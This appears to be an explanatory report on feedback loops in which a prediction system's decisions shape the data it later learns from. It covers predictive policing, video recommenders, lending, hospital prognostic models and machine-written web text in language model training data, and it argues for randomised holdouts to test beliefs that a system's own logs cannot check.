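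*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn. One officer patrols either region A or region B each day. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

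If the regions have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the officer's long-run share of time in A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. Nearly all recorded crimes then come from B, which supports the self-confirming belief that nearly all crime happens there.

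The drift can take a very long time. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B's share would reach 90 percent only after about 3.5 trillion recorded crimes. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, as does discarding old records, which PredPol does. In a simulation with Oakland data where 1 percent of the balls disappeared each day, patrols moved almost entirely to the busier of two regions within 1,000 days, although that region's correct share was 57 percent.

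Ensign and colleagues' correction is to throw away some of the crimes that officers find. If the officer spends a share p of days in A, the department keeps each crime found in A with probability 1 − p and each crime found in B with probability p. The expected numbers of new balls per day are then

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p,

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the true rates. The department can apply this filter without changing PredPol itself, and in simulations the software's forecasts then fluctuated around the correct values.

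Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If these reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries in the 10 and 11 percent example, the urn formula gives B 53.6 percent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4. But this assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. If people in one region distrust the police and rarely call them, the filter will not correct the resulting error.

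Older policing methods can also produce feedback loops. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing with real crime records from Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Traditional hot-spot maps, which send officers to places with many past crimes, also developed a bias. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some cases both methods sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

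*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 target squares chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analyst's, but total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly, and the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ detectably. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, so Brantingham and colleagues suggest that officers made more arrests because the algorithm had found places with more crime. But this ratio cannot rule out a feedback loop, because extra patrols could raise recorded crimes and arrests together.

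The trial also compared the algorithm only with analysts, who may have shared its biases. The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders ran the trial.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) makes a more informative comparison using field data from a large US jurisdiction. In November 2019 its police added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol predicted, which changed the squares it flagged. The software kept calculating the old squares without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare squares shown to officers with squares of similar risk that were not shown. Flagging a square to officers prevented about 3 serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3, and the crimes did not seem to move to neighboring squares. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and the additional arrests in those incidents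 were disproportionately of Black people.

The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. When patrols deter burglars, police record fewer burglaries and the software sends officers elsewhere. If the software predicted traffic offences, patrols would record more of them and the software would send more patrols. One of PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction did follow the second pattern, with reports of shots fired roughly doubling in flagged squares. But serious crime fell by several times as much, so the overall effect of the loop was probably to push patrols away from flagged squares.

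The flagged squares also changed over time, whereas in a complete runaway the forecast would have kept flagging the same few. The original version of the forecast flagged 1,924 squares at least once in about nine months. Nearly half of them were on the list for fewer than six day shifts, and only 6 percent for more than 100.

Patrols may not deter crime everywhere. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, property crime fell under one patrol strategy but violent crime rose under two. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programmes, rates the approach ineffective.

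### Recommendation

Suppose a viewer enjoys comedy and cooking equally and finishes one in five videos of either kind. If a platform shows her 90 comedy videos and 10 cooking videos, it will record 18 finished comedy videos and 2 finished cooking videos. A system that only counts finished videos will rate her preference for comedy nine times as high and show her even less cooking. Dividing by the number of videos shown corrects the mistake, giving 20 percent for both. But if the platform has stopped showing her cooking videos, it can't calculate a completion rate for them.

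Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this confusion of exposure with preference using only simulated data. They gave 100 users fixed tastes, then repeatedly trained recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. The users' choices became more alike but no more satisfying, and users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing on such data favours new recommenders that resemble the old one. In later simulations with several datasets, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested.

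Platforms can test for missed preferences by showing people things the system would have left out. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that did this on a short-video platform with billions of users. If the researchers had randomly divided only the users, both groups would have shared one library, and a video that became popular through one group would also have reached the other. They therefore divided the videos as well. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, which later had to compete without reserved slots.

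The reserved slots more than doubled the number of videos that received over 100 positive interactions within a week. The number that received over 10 million within three months rose by 54 percent. Evidently the usual recommender had been failing to recommend videos that many people would like, because it predicted little interest in them and so never collected the views that would have corrected the prediction. Correcting these mistakes accounted for only part of the increase, since video makers in the exploring group also responded by producing more successful videos.

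A single recommendation may be enough to start a correction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a randomised experiment on a Chinese platform that wanted its users to sleep more. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The boost ended for each user after one such video appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the campaign used the app 14.75 percent more during those hours than the others, and were still using it 3.6 percent more eight weeks later.

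Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrity entertainment and that the campaign provided the missing evidence. Afterwards, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds rose by 3.9 percent, but the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 percent, which is surprisingly little if the recommender had been undersupplying them. Perhaps some users had got into the habit of staying up later, and the recommender adapted to that. The experiment is good evidence that a small change had lasting effects, but weaker evidence of why it did.

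A platform's data can still contain a lot of information about real preferences. Using field data from Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found that recommending a title makes people more likely to watch it, but that choosing the right people to recommend it to matters more.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) reports four experiments that showed nearly 9,000 participants more partisan recommendations on a site imitating YouTube and detected no polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) describes a study which found that someone following YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically watch. These studies are evidence against some claims about radicalisation,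 but they don't test whether YouTube's estimates of people's tastes are correct. YouTube could underestimate a viewer's interest in cooking for years without affecting her politics.

### Lending and medicine

For lending, this report offers an argument rather than field data. Banks have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse. Ensign and colleagues note that courts, similarly, learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them. Suppose a bank refuses a group of applicants because it predicts that 40 percent would default, when the true figure is 15 percent. If it lent to 400 of these applicants, chosen at random, and 60 defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Records from a rival bank that accepted some of them would be less reliable, because the rival may have picked the safest.

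Hospitals usually see what happens to their patients, but a prediction may have changed the treatment, as in a radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025). Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group would still survive that long, but only 20 of the fast group would. The hospital's model correctly predicts that the fast group will do worse, so the hospital stops treating them, and 20 more patients die within six months.

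Researchers often judge such models by their AUC, the probability that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of the deaths now occur in the group predicted to do worse.

Another common check, calibration, compares predicted survival rates with actual ones. It would show that 20 percent of the fast group survived instead of the predicted 40. But a helpful model would also fail this check, because better treatment changes survival too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. If the hospital retrains its model, the new one will correctly predict 20 percent and the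 hospital will continue to withhold treatment. The new model is performatively stable, because further retraining will produce the same model.

A model's AUC can fall because using the model helps patients. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective drug to patients the model rates as high-risk, those patients will do better and become harder to tell apart from low-risk patients. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore withdraw a model that was helping its patients.

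These results are theorems and numerical examples, not field data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, in which a hospital uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10 percent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO. The prediction that they will die is then self-fulfilling, and it sustains the self-confirming belief that ECMO could not save them.

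Some of the patients who went untreated would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction may change only how an outcome comes about, and that this also prevents doctors from learning what treatment could have done. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback, but it would not show how untreated patients would have fared with treatment.

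### Machine-written text on the web

Language model developers face a similar problem because much of their training data comes from the web, where models now write many of the pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of eligible web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The researchers ran two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare.

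The machine-written share of training text could differ from 24 percent, because that figure includes pages that a model only edited and counts long and short pages equally, and because developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues also summarise other measurements with different results. An audit of American newspapers found detectable AI use in about 9 percent of articles from summer 2025. Among newly published English-language articles, the machine-written share was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

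It is much less clear whether machine-written text has damaged released models. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with machine-written pages and one without, and compare them. There seems to be no such public comparison for a leading model released in 2025 or 2026. In laboratory experiments, the damage was worst when real data was discarded at every round of training, but developers do not build released models that way.

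Developers also train models on synthetic text on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models, released in 2024, on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text. The models did well on reasoning tests for their size but poorly on trivia, which Microsoft attributed to their having too few parameters to store many facts. So models trained partly on synthetic text can be capable, at least when developers select the text carefully. But these results don't show how the same models would have done on trivia with more human text.

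Frontier models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread, which is evidence against a general collapse but much weaker evidence against a loss of rare facts. Suppose 95 percent of a test's questions concern well-known facts and 5 percent concern facts that only one or two web pages mention. If accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent on the well-known facts and falls from 40 to 20 percent on the rare ones, the overall score still rises from 78 to 86.5 percent. Better training methods and more computing power could produce the gain while machine-written text contributed to the loss. The loss may also go unnoticed if the model can look up the rare facts on the web.

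Rare facts may be more likely than others to be replaced by plausible guesses. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and found machine-written text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group, compared with 11.6 percent in the most connected. The less connected sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and such sites may be the only source for facts about themselves. But the breeder may have used a language model to write an accurate page, and detecting machine-written text doesn't show whether its content is fact or a plausible guess.

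### What a system's own logs leave out

A randomised holdout is a set of randomly chosen cases in which the system's prediction does not determine the decision. If a bank lends to a randomly chosen one in 50 of the applicants it would normally refuse, it can count each borrower as 50 applicants to estimate how the whole group would repay.

To test a belief, a holdout must vary the thing the belief is about. Su and colleagues had to divide the videos as well as the users to discover that their recommender was missing good videos. In Los Angeles, randomising between an algorithm and an analyst could show which led to more arrests, but not whether both were sending officers to the wrong places. A hospital could randomly choose which clinics see a model's predictions and compare deaths, which would reveal the harm that can't be seen from a rising AUC. But to learn whether radiotherapy helps patients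 with fast-growing tumours, it would have to randomise the treatment itself, which is ethical only if doctors are unsure whether it helps.

Some holdouts do not deprive anyone of a service they would otherwise get. For example, Jabri used squares that PredPol had predicted but not delivered to officers to estimate what happened when officers did not act on a prediction. Any organisation can create such a holdout by storing forecasts for a random subset of cases without showing them to decision-makers.

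Randomisation cannot correct a faulty measurement. If officers patrolled squares at random, their records would still omit drug use in private homes. Lum and Isaac therefore used a health survey, but they applied its national rates to one city, and some people may have hidden their drug use. Victims' reports can also mislead. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime, whatever the true crime rate. To test whether language models are losing rare facts, researchers would likewise need answers from sources such as land registers or museum catalogues, because an answer key compiled from the web could contain the same errors as the training data.
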